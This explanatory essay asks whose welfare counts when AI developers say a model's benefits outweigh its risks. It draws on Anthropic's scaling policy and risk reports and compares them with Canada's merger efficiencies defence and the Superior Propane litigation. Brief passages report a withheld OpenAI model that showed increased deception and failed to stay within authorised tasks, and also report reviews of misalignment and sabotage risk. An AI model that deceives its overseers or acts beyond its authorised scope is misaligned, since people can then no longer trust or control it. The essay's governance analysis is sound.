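# Whose welfare counts when AI developers claim that benefits outweigh safety risks

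## What is being weighed, and the terms needed to compare it

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many now publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses severe risks and decides whether to build or release a model. Some also publish a risk-benefit determination, the company's conclusion on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The idea that enough public benefit can excuse a public harm is much older than AI. From 1986 to 2023, Canadian competition law contained an explicit version of it, the efficiencies defence, which let companies complete a merger that hurt competition if the merger saved enough resources.

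Suppose a developer builds a model that is much better than its predecessor at medical research and writing software. Tests suggest that the model is also slightly better at helping someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards stop most such requests, but probably not all. The developer releases the model and says that the benefits outweigh the risks.

Both the benefit and the risk in this case are plausible. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, expects frontier AI to speed up scientific discovery and transform healthcare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a danger threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce and use chemical or biological weapons. In the same document, the company aims for benefits that exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large".

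Checking a claim that an AI model's benefits outweigh its safety risks requires knowing whose benefits and whose risks the company counted. Patients may get a drug sooner, programmers may finish work faster, and shareholders may earn more. The danger of an attack falls on the people who live where it happens, and many of them are third parties, who don't make, own or use the model. A calculation that covers only the company and its customers can give a very different result from one that includes third parties.

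The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Faster drug development and a higher risk of attack are both forecasts, and the evidence for each is thin. The model therefore stays off the market if the developer bears the burden, and is released if its critics do.

Even when the figures are agreed, people can still disagree about whether one group's gain can excuse another group's danger. Some safety rules set a risk limit, a level of risk that no benefit may excuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites two. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and in the British nuclear industry a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable". Neither limit depends on how useful the aircraft or the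 power station is.

### A price rise in a small market

Economists have exact terms for who gains and who loses from a change, which an invented market illustrates. In this market, two firms deliver cylinders of welding gas to workshops in one region. Each cylinder costs $10 to supply, and competition keeps the price at $10. At that price the workshops buy 100 cylinders a day. Each $1 increase in the price reduces daily sales by ten cylinders, so at $20 nobody buys.

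Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Here the average buyer would have paid $15 and pays $10, so consumer surplus is $5 on each of 100 cylinders, or $500 a day. Producer surplus is the difference between what sellers receive and the least they would have accepted, which is zero here because price equals cost.

Now the two firms merge. The nearest remaining rival is far away and cannot deliver for less than $12, so the merged firm raises its price to $12 and sells 80 cylinders. It also closes a duplicate depot, which cuts its cost to $9 a cylinder.

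| Dollars per day | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers (consumer surplus) | 500 | 320 | −180 |
| Owners (producer surplus) | 0 | 240 | +240 |
| Everyone | 500 | 560 | +60 |

Of the buyers' $180 loss, $160 goes to the owners, because workshops pay $2 more for each of the 80 cylinders still sold. This is a transfer, which moves money from one group to another without changing the total. The other $20 is lost on the 20 cylinders that nobody buys any more. Workshops valued these at between $10 and $12, on average a dollar more than they cost to supply. Nobody receives that lost value, which economists call deadweight loss. The owners' gain of $240 is the $160 transfer plus $80 of real savings, a dollar on each of the 80 cylinders.

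Markets are rarely as competitive as this one was at the start. If the firms had already been charging more than their costs, they too would lose something on each lost sale. A diagram in DaCosta's *Efficiencies Analysis in Canada* (2019) counts this as additional deadweight loss. If the cost is $8 before the merger and $7 after it, with the same prices as in the earlier example, the 20 lost sales also eliminate $40 of margin, and the net gain to everyone falls from $60 to $20.

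On the original figures, someone who cares only about the total approves of the merger, because the $80 of savings exceeds the $20 of deadweight loss. Someone who cares about the workshops objects, because they lose $180. The two agree on every number and disagree only about how to treat the $160.

In the first kind of comparison, even small savings can offset the loss. A saving of 25 cents a cylinder, 2.5 percent of the original cost, would have matched the deadweight loss from a 20 percent price rise. Oliver Williamson (2005), the economist who set out this trade-off in 1968, argued that the savings from a merger could easily outweigh the deadweight loss. He also accepted that courts might want to hear only substantial claims of savings, because such claims are costly to litigate.

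The danger from an AI model resembles deadweight loss because nobody receives what the victims of an attack lose, but it also resembles a transfer because the people who lose are often different from the people who gain. The argument that transfers cancel out therefore does not apply to this danger, and a favourable total does not settle what the exposed people are owed.

### Terms for danger

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal that caused it. The workshops are at least customers, so the merged firm loses sales when it overcharges them. A person who dies in an attack that an AI model made easier may never have heard of the model, and the developer's accounts will not include the danger to that person. Safety work has the same problem in reverse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, notes that a developer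 that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive cost itself, while the benefit goes to society.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. One framework described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) splits a harm into how often someone attempts it, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how bad the result is. In an invented example, there are two serious attempts a year, each has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, and a successful attempt kills 10,000 people. That makes 200 expected deaths a year. If a new model raises the chance of success to 1.1 percent, expected deaths rise to 220. Even at 1 percent, nobody dies in nearly every year, but about once in fifty years 10,000 people do. A steady toll of 200 deaths a year has the same expected value, so expected value may be a poor guide to how much a society should fear each.

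The Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The gas merger passes because the owners could pay the workshops $180 and keep $60. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that the payment need only be possible in theory, so the owners don't have to make it. If they did, nobody would be worse off and somebody would be better off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. The test is easiest to accept where money could fully compensate the losers, and much harder to apply where the losers may be dead.

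Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model or an industry imposes. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to some baseline, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several in use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. In the invented example used earlier, the new model adds 20 expected deaths a year compared with a world without modern AI. If rival models already on the market have raised the chance of a successful attack to 1.08 percent, the new model adds only 4 compared with them.

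There is a decent case for using the smaller number, marginal risk, because it measures what this one release changes. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally sensible to measure, partly because absolute risk is so hard to estimate. If a model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere, holding it back protects few people. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, treats the added risk as minimal in that case.

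Small marginal risks add up when many models are released. If ten more models follow, each adding 4 expected deaths a year to the total, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the industry's total rises from 20 expected deaths a year to 60. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this build-up, and its review of developers' policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar worry, that comparing new models with poorly protected ones already in circulation makes progressively worse models look acceptable. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), if companies also count the risk they expect from future rival models as part of the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others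 to.

Releasing a model that is only as risky as a competitor's may still increase total risk. Williams and colleagues point out that some harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of people using risky models, and that two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either is alone. Marginal risk also needs to be stated as an absolute amount, not a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* gives the example that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

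### Why compare an AI release with a merger

Merger review is a public authority's check on whether a merger would damage competition. In Canada, the Commissioner of Competition, who heads the Competition Bureau, can take a merger to a specialised court, the Competition Tribunal, which can forbid it or order the firms to undo it. Most mergers never reach the Tribunal. According to *Bill C-249* (Shaw, 2002), a briefing for members of Parliament, only about 2 percent of the mergers the Bureau had examined up to 2002 raised a problem under the law.

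Under Canada's efficiencies defence, the Competition Tribunal could not block a harmful merger if the efficiency gains were "greater than, and will offset" the harm to competition. Competition Bureau Canada's *Merger Enforcement Guidelines* (2011) treated these as two requirements, so the gains had to both exceed the harm and compensate for it. Judges had to work out what this meant in practice, especially in *Superior Propane*, a dispute over two propane suppliers. Parliament repealed the defence in December 2023. Competition Bureau Canada (2023) then said the defence had allowed mergers harmful to Canadians to proceed.

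The comparison is useful because this law required a tribunal to weigh private claims of public benefit against public harm. The merging firms had reason to exaggerate their savings, just as AI developers have reason to exaggerate the benefits of their models, but an opponent with access to the evidence could challenge them. Shaw notes that Parliament had not specified whose gains and losses counted, so the judges had to decide that too and give reasons. DaCosta, an official at the Bureau, counted only two contested cases in which the defence had succeeded by 2019, so the record is more useful for its detailed arguments than for statistics.

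Two differences limit how far the merger comparison applies to AI. The harm from a merger is mostly higher prices, which can be compared with savings because both are measured in dollars, though the Bureau's guidelines also count losses in service, quality and choice. An AI-assisted attack can kill people, and weighing those deaths against faster software development requires putting both on one scale. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions made under high uncertainty, where much of the harm is hard to measure.

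Merger harm is also often reversible. The Tribunal could dissolve a merger after the firms had completed it, and customers who had paid too much for a few years could go back to paying less. Reversal is costly, though, and sometimes comes too late for a rival that has closed. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, says its members' frameworks concentrate on risks that are "severe and irreversible". A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one that others have downloaded, and withdrawing a model after an attack cannot undo the deaths it caused.

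## What AI developers say about benefits, and who decides

Anthropic's safety framework recently began requiring the company to publish a risk-benefit determination every few months, so its documents are the best place to see how a developer considers benefits in safety decisions. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". This left little role for benefits, because a model with unacceptable risks had to wait even if it was useful. The research institute GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version also committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

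Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026 because of competition. It argues that if one careful company stops work while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the safeguards it expects to achieve regardless of what others do from the stricter ones it thinks the whole industry needs, and it doesn't promise to meet the stricter ones alone. A company that may take more risk than it would like the industry to accept has to justify doing so, and it can use the benefits of AI as the justification.

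### How Anthropic reaches its decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models, plus any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards for each type of threat, then gives an overall rating. It must also explain "whether, and if so why" it believes that corresponding benefits justify the risks.

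The policy devotes one sentence to this last step. It sets no method for measuring benefits, no rule on whose benefits count beyond the phrase "the world at large", and no general risk limit. The closest it comes to a limit is for models that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to match them. Outside those cases, both the size of the benefits and the amount of risk they can excuse are open to argument.

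Anthropic also counts a wider range of benefits than of risks. It counts only catastrophic risks, in four categories: sabotage by AI models, research that AI automates and dangerously accelerates, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of new ones. It handles other harms through its usage rules and separate research. It sets no such limit on benefits, so a discount for charities counts in its favour, while an ordinary fraud committed with its models doesn't count against it. If a catastrophe would be so large that everyday harms hardly affect the result, everyday benefits hardly affect it either.

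Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the assessment and any release plans. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that appoints some of the company's directors.

The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a decision only when a marginal-risk comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in it. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk while the industry's absolute risk is high, it must also publish a comparison with competitors, an analysis of the benefits of staying at the frontier, and an account of what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Neither requirement applies to a decision that rests on benefits alone. The two officers could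 approve a model themselves after concluding that its risks are high in absolute terms but its benefits are higher. The board could presumably still overrule them, but the policy wouldn't require it to review the decision first.

Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, a power it gained in April 2026. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust approves the choice. They say whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with its key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. These topics don't include benefits. A reviewer could dispute the risk-benefit determination as a key claim, but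 Anthropic selects reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, which doesn't prepare them well to judge how much a genomics tool helps patients.

### The benefits on Anthropic's list

Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* was the first under the new rules. Anthropic counted only the benefits it thought it contributed beyond those of the industry as a whole, so the list leaves out most of what its customers pay for, such as faster programming. It also leaves out profits.

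| Claimed benefit | Who gains first | Figure given |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts on Claude subscriptions | Non-profit organisations | 70 to 75 percent off |
| Extra support for users doing socially valuable work, and life-science partnerships | Those users and research institutes | None |
| Genomics tools and connections to scientific literature | Scientists | Over 10,000 scientists used the connections in 28 days |
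| Methods for training models to behave as intended and checking that they do | Other developers and safety researchers | None |
| Published defences against theft of models and against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round safeguards | Other developers, and people whom an attack would harm | None |
| The scaling policy, as an example to copy | Other developers and regulators | None |
| Advice on export controls and on AI laws | Governments | None |
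| Data on how people use AI and how it may affect jobs and elections | Researchers and the public | None |
| Published tests of dangerous abilities and misbehaviour in its own models | Researchers and the public | None |

Neither figure measures a result. The discount is largely a transfer from Anthropic to the charities, like the extra $2 a cylinder in the gas example, except that here the customers gain. It adds to the total benefit only where a charity uses Claude to do something it would not otherwise have done. The count of scientists measures use, and the value of that use depends on what they discovered and whether they would have discovered it anyway.

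Anthropic's separate *2026 Public Benefit Report* gives better figures. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, where it used to take up to a day. Digital dashboards that a team in Burkina Faso built with Claude flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Security specialists used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. Many of the people who gain in these cases are third parties, so third parties can be on both the benefit and the risk side of the comparison. But these figures don't measure the benefit itself, which depends, for example, on whether someone fixes a flaw before an attacker finds it and whether a faster report changes what doctors do.

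Anthropic concluded, without adding up the items on its February list, that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company "in position to carry out a number of potentially beneficial activities". So the benefit it set against the risks was mainly its own place among the leading developers, and the table shows what it hoped to do with that place. The argument has some merit, because a competitive company can more easily work out how to make safety measures cheap enough for such companies to use, and governments may listen more to a firm that builds the models. Anthropic rated the risks low or very low in February, so it didn't need large benefits to outweigh them, but it added that the benefits section might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose.

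Anthropic named one important downside that it couldn't estimate. Building strong models may speed up its rivals, who can copy its outputs, infer its methods or raise money because of its success, and who may not have comparable safeguards. Anthropic thought it unclear whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster development leaves less time for safety research and regulation, it said, but might help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian states. The company called all this a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" and didn't change its conclusion.

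Benefits did affect one specific decision. Anthropic uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to block help with known biological weapons. Extending them to everything that might help an expert team design a new weapon would also block legitimate biology, and the company worried about the harm to life-science research. Anthropic wasn't sure that any way of making this risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test "from a societal point of view". So it left the wider filters out, rating the risk as low "with substantial uncertainty". This decision is easier to examine than the general verdict because it concerns a particular safeguard. Leaving the wider filters out could benefit researchers and their future patients, but it could also endanger anyone a new pathogen might reach. Anthropic didn't estimate the size of the benefit or the danger.

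Estimates of that danger came later, in Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*, which covered the company's models up to mid-July. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). By his account, Anthropic put the chance that a given hostile group attempts a new weapon far worse than COVID-19 at 1 to 10 percent, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 percent, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. For ten such groups, the range would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, which matches the range he reports. Mowshowitz thinks the last of the three estimates is "crazy low", especially for accidents. The range is too wide to settle much, but a critic can see which estimate to dispute. The February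 list of benefits has no comparable series of estimates, for example from a genomics tool to months saved to patients treated.

The benefits in the August report, as Mowshowitz lists them, lean heavily on restraint and good conduct:

- limiting an early model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations before any wider release
- refusing to give way on surveillance and autonomous weapons
- supporting state safety laws and opposing federal rules that would override them
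- strong safeguards and rules on keeping data
- work on the character, alignment and welfare of models
- publishing information about risks, and answering to independent parties
- engaging with the loss of jobs
- helping with especially beneficial uses

Mowshowitz reports no figures for these. He also mentions a general framework for advanced AI and the claim that Anthropic has succeeded commercially while behaving responsibly. Most of the gains would go to the public, which fits the aim of benefiting the world. Listing the safeguards as a benefit is doubtful, however, because Anthropic already allows for them when it rates each risk, so they are counted twice. They count as a benefit only to the extent that other companies copy them, which is how the February report presented them.

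Anthropic's risk ratings rose between the two reports, but it still concluded that the benefits of the August models outweighed the risks. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, reported that Anthropic had raised its rating for the risk of misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Mowshowitz found that the company had also retroactively changed one of February's ratings for biological weapons from "very low" to "low". According to a Benzinga article carried by Webull, Anthropic accepted that the cost-benefit result could change as its systems grow more capable. Anthropic gives no figure for the benefits and sets no limit on the risk, so outsiders can't tell how far the ratings would have to rise before Anthropic's conclusion changed.

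### Other developers' frameworks

xAI, which develops the Grok models, made the most direct claim for benefits in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). It argued that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh a risk that a particular benchmark, or standard test, has identified. Its example was a model that could help cyberattackers but might help defenders more. Here the benefit and the harm are of the same kind, because both come down to how many attacks succeed, so nobody has to decide how much medical research a death is worth. Some people could still lose, since the organisations with good defenders may not be the ones that attackers choose.

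Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) also made benefits a factor in the company's decisions, but only for risks below set limits. Meta said that it would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophe if it could not reduce that danger, and that it would not release a model that gave significant help towards one.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind stated their main tests in terms of risk. OpenAI's test in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. Google DeepMind's test in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was whether the company had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Benefits can still affect how people interpret words like "sufficiently" and "acceptable", since people tend to accept more risk from something they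 find useful. Anthropic's version at least requires the company to state the trade-off where others can see it.

### Models held back

Companies have kept some models internal because they failed the company's own tests, or for other reasons. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported that the model fell short of the company's standards on alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI said it had missed a standard, and did not claim that the model's benefits were too small.

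Anthropic's reasons for withholding a model are less clear. In its August report, it disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which is "somewhat more capable" than Claude Mythos 5 and which it doesn't plan to release. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of finding the causes of past problems in Anthropic's own work, Model 2 solved 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 solved 50.3 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that scored about 85 percent would be able to replace its research staff. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for keeping Model 2 internal, including that it is specialised for internal work, that it is too dangerous to release, and that releasing it would help rivals catch up.

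Anthropic decided not to release Model 2 but still uses it, so the company gets faster research while customers and patients get nothing from the model directly. Outsiders gain only if that research later produces safer or more useful products. They still bear some of the risk, because someone could steal the model, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's security measures don't aim to stop the intelligence services of hostile states. Withholding Model 2 therefore removes most of the public benefit but only part of the public risk, and a risk-benefit determination for it has to depend almost entirely on what Anthropic will do with its lead.

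Anthropic tried to reduce the risks of Claude Mythos Preview before widening access to models of its class. It first gave the model to selected cybersecurity professionals through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences. In June 2026 it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Dianne Na Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released it then because it had more confidence in its guardrails. Fable 5 blocks responses in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a weaker model usually answers instead.

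This sequence fits a view that Amodei (2026) sets out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers it "fundamentally the wrong way" to ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks, as if the risk were fixed, because developers can reduce it. His point also applies to the determinations he approves, since a model can pass a cost-benefit test and still carry a danger that a few more months of work would have removed. To justify releasing the model now, a company would have to compare it with the same model released later with better safeguards. The gain from releasing early is only what people would lose by waiting.

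### The company as judge in its own case

Anthropic's executives and owners gain when the company grows, and its chief executive makes the final decision on whether benefits outweigh risks. Mowshowitz says of the August verdict that the company "cannot be objective about this". He sees merit in several of the benefits it claims but thinks they fall far short of what he had hoped for from Anthropic.

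What Anthropic counts as a benefit makes the conflict worse. If the main benefit is that the company stays at the frontier, a release that strengthens it commercially also adds to the claimed public good. Its profits and its public case therefore both favor release until a model becomes very dangerous. Anthropic writes that it doesn't want to preserve its position "at all costs", but it doesn't specify which harms or risks would be too great to accept.

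Anthropic also writes its own thresholds. Until May 2026, the one for new biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a capable group make them. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that, according to the August report, Anthropic's models may significantly help relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said it made the change so that the threshold would more closely track the danger it is concerned about. That may well be right, since almost any good research tool gives an expert some help. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and nobody outside the company has to agree.

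Defenders of this arrangement can reply that nobody else knows the models as well. This is a strong reply on many technical questions, because outsiders learned of Model 2 only when Anthropic disclosed it. But the company has also missed problems in its own systems. The office of Representative Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic that an incident in April 2026 went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Mowshowitz describes another lapse, in which roughly 50,000 contractors exchanged 133 million messages with models over almost a year while the biological filters were off, because the system had labelled the traffic as internal. Even if a company knows its models best, it has no special insight into how much danger people outside it would accept in return for faster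 research.

Outside review has been a real check on the parts of Anthropic's reports it has covered. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, with access to an unredacted copy. In May, METR published a review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research, followed by a second version because Anthropic intended to revise the section. The second version, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, found that Anthropic's conclusion about the model's abilities, and so about its risk, rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, since the model had reached the top of most of the tests. METR reviewed only the risk argument in that section, while the benefits and the determination were in a different part of the report. Mowshowitz and The Next Web both note that the Trust could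 have asked for an outside review of the August report and had not done so.

Publishing the reasons also helps. Despite his objections, Mowshowitz calls himself a big fan of the August report because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet. Critics can dispute a published probability or notice that an old rating has changed. They have much less to examine on benefits, because the published reasons are mostly lists of activities. No one has to answer the critics, either. A critic of a Risk Report can publish a reply, and Casar could send a letter, but neither can challenge the claimed benefits before a body like Canada's Competition Tribunal, so the decision stays with the company.

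## Welfare standards and the Superior Propane case

In Canada, a company that claimed public benefits for a harmful merger had to persuade the Competition Tribunal that the benefits were large enough. The Commissioner of Competition argued against the company, and a court of appeal could review the Tribunal's decision. The fullest argument of this kind concerned Superior Propane's purchase of ICG Propane, which joined the country's two largest retail propane distributors. The case ran from 1998 to 2003. In its first decision, the Tribunal found that the merger would save real resources but leave customers worse off, and the parties spent much of the remaining time arguing about whose gains and losses should count.

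### The text of section 96

Section 92 of the Competition Act allowed the Tribunal to act only against a merger that substantially lessened or prevented competition. Section 96 contained the efficiencies defence. Its first subsection required that the gains in efficiency be greater than the "effects" of the lost competition and offset them, and that an order against the merger would probably prevent those gains. The second required the Tribunal to consider whether the gains would increase exports or replace imports. The third excluded savings that came only from "a redistribution of income".

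This last exclusion stopped companies from presenting a transfer as a saving. If two buyers merge and use their new bargaining power to force a supplier's price down, they gain only what the supplier loses, and nobody saves any labour, fuel or equipment. A merger that cuts a company's tax bill similarly shifts the burden to other taxpayers. So Superior couldn't claim the extra money it would collect from customers as a gain in efficiency. But the Act had no matching rule about losses and didn't define "effects", so the judges had to work out whether the customers' loss counted against the merger.

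### Five standards

In *The Commissioner of Competition v. Superior Propane Inc* (2002), the Competition Tribunal compared five welfare standards, which are rules about whose gains and losses count in a decision and how much. It drew mostly on a report by Peter Townley, an economist who testified for the Commissioner. Townley used A for the savings, B for the transfer from buyers to owners, and C for the deadweight loss. In the invented gas-cylinder merger described earlier, A is $80 a day, B is $160 and C is $20.

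Under the price standard, an authority approves a merger only if it doesn't increase the firms' market power, meaning their ability to hold prices above the competitive level. The firms' cost savings are irrelevant, even if they would bring prices down. American courts in the 1960s applied a similar standard and sometimes treated savings as a reason to block a merger. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the US Supreme Court recognised that consumers might benefit from the merger, but ruled against it to protect small, locally owned shops.

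Under the modified price standard, savings count if they are large enough to keep the price from rising. The gas merger fails this standard because it raises the price even though it lowers costs. Townley thought the standard too strict, since it would block a merger that raised prices slightly but saved an enormous amount.

Under the consumer surplus standard, the savings must exceed everything the buyers lose, so A must be greater than B + C. The gas merger fails again, because it saves $80 and buyers lose $180. A merger can pass this Canadian version of the standard and still leave every buyer worse off, because the owners may keep all the savings. Elsewhere, a consumer standard usually just tests whether buyers end up better or worse off.

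Under the total surplus standard, a dollar counts the same whoever has it. The owners gain A + B and the buyers lose B + C. The transfer, B, cancels, so a merger passes if A is greater than C, as in the gas example.

Townley devised the balancing weights approach. A dollar to the owners counts as one, a dollar to the buyers counts as some number w, and the merger passes if the owners' gain, A + B, is greater than the buyers' weighted loss, w × (B + C). Instead of choosing w in advance, the Tribunal could calculate the value at which the two sides are equal and then ask whether buyers' dollars deserve more weight than that. For the gas merger, that value is 240 divided by 180, or 1.33. Someone who thinks a workshop's dollar matters 1.5 times as much as an owner's would block the merger.

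### The litigation

On 7 December 1998, the day Superior acquired ICG, the Commissioner asked the Tribunal to dissolve the merger. In August 2000 the Tribunal found a substantial loss of competition in nearly all of the country's local propane markets and in coordinating supply for customers with sites across the country, a service only these two firms offered. Without the efficiencies defence, it would have made Superior sell all of ICG.

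Two of the three members, Justice Nadon and Dr Schwartz, nevertheless let the merger stand. They accepted that it would save $29.2 million a year for ten years, and they weighed only the deadweight loss against those savings. Higher prices would cause a deadweight loss of about $3 million a year, and the majority allowed at most another $3 million for some ICG services and pricing plans that Superior might drop. Christine Lloyd, the third member, dissented.

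The Commissioner was in an awkward position because his own office's guidelines had recommended the total surplus standard. Mondaq's *Superior Propane When Efficiencies Prevail but Overwhelm the System* quotes the guidelines' reasoning that when a dollar passes from buyer to seller, "it cannot be determined a priori who is more deserving". The Commissioner changed his mind while opposing this merger, and appealed.

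In April 2001 the Federal Court of Appeal, in *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v. Superior Propane Inc* (2001), ruled that the Tribunal had erred in law. Section 1.1 of the Act gave four reasons for protecting competition: an efficient and adaptable economy, Canadian participation in world markets, a fair chance for small and medium-sized businesses, and competitive prices and choice for consumers. The Court accepted that section 96 put efficiency first, in that a merger must go ahead if its gains exceed and offset its anticompetitive effects. But those effects had to include every harm to competition relevant to the four aims, so the Tribunal couldn't ignore what customers lost. The Court declined to choose a formula, though it thought the balancing weights approach would be acceptable. Ware (2001), in *Is Competition Economics "Beyond the Ken of Judges"?*, called the ruling "a stunning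 rebuke" to the Tribunal.

The Tribunal heard the case again in October 2001, without new evidence, and reached the same result in April 2002. It disputed much of the Court's reading of parliamentary history, but accepted that it had to consider the transfer. The Commissioner estimated the transfer at $40.5 million a year and now wanted all of it added to the deadweight loss. The majority refused because it thought this amounted to the consumer surplus standard, under which the efficiencies defence would almost never succeed. It said it would have used balancing weights if there had been enough evidence about the incomes of customers and shareholders to judge whether a particular weight was reasonable.

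Instead, the majority looked for the part of the transfer that was harmful to society, and the only affected group it could identify was low-income households that had no good alternative to propane. About 102,465 households in the poorest fifth bought bottled propane and spent an average of $277 a year on it, or $28.4 million together. An 11 percent price rise would transfer 9.2 percent of that, about $2.6 million, to Superior. Adding the $6 million of deadweight loss gave $8.6 million, or $11.2 million if the households' loss was counted twice, still far below $29.2 million. On these figures, their loss would have had to count almost nine times as heavily as deadweight loss to change the result.

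The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on the other $37.9 million, which the majority treated as neutral. About nine-tenths of the propane went to non-household customers such as farms, restaurants and large industrial companies, and the majority had little evidence on whether the owners of these businesses were richer or poorer than Superior's owners. If it had treated 57 percent of the whole transfer as harmful, the merger would have failed. Lloyd dissented again, counting the full $40.5 million as harmful because the Act promised competitive prices to consumers regardless of income. She also gave weight to unmeasured harms.

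The Commissioner appealed once more and lost in January 2003. In *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v. Superior Propane Inc* (2003), the Federal Court of Appeal decided by two to one that the Tribunal had followed its instructions. The Court agreed with the Commissioner that nobody had properly introduced evidence that counting the whole transfer would make the defence useless. But it held that the balancing weights approach itself ruled out counting the whole transfer automatically, because the Tribunal could not then consider who the customers and shareholders were. Justice Létourneau, dissenting in part, differed on the treatment of monopolies and objected that a tribunal should not criticise a court whose rulings bind it. *Can Efficiencies Save Anti-Competitive Mergers in Canada?* records that the Commissioner would not appeal again. After more than four years of litigation, no court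 had set a weight, and the Supreme Court of Canada did not interpret the defence until 2015, in *Tervita*, a case largely about proof.

### The merger under each standard

The table uses the Commissioner's $40.5 million for the transfer and the Tribunal's upper limit of $6 million for the deadweight loss.

| Standard | Test | Superior Propane, $ million a year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | No increase in market power | Less competition in nearly all local markets | Blocked |
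| Modified price | No price rise | Average rise of 8 percent, on the Commissioner's estimate | Blocked |
| Consumer surplus | A greater than B + C | 29.2 against 46.5 | Blocked |
| Total surplus | A greater than C | 29.2 against 6 | Allowed |
| Balancing weights | A + B greater than w × (B + C) | 69.7 against w × 46.5 | Allowed if w is below 1.5 |

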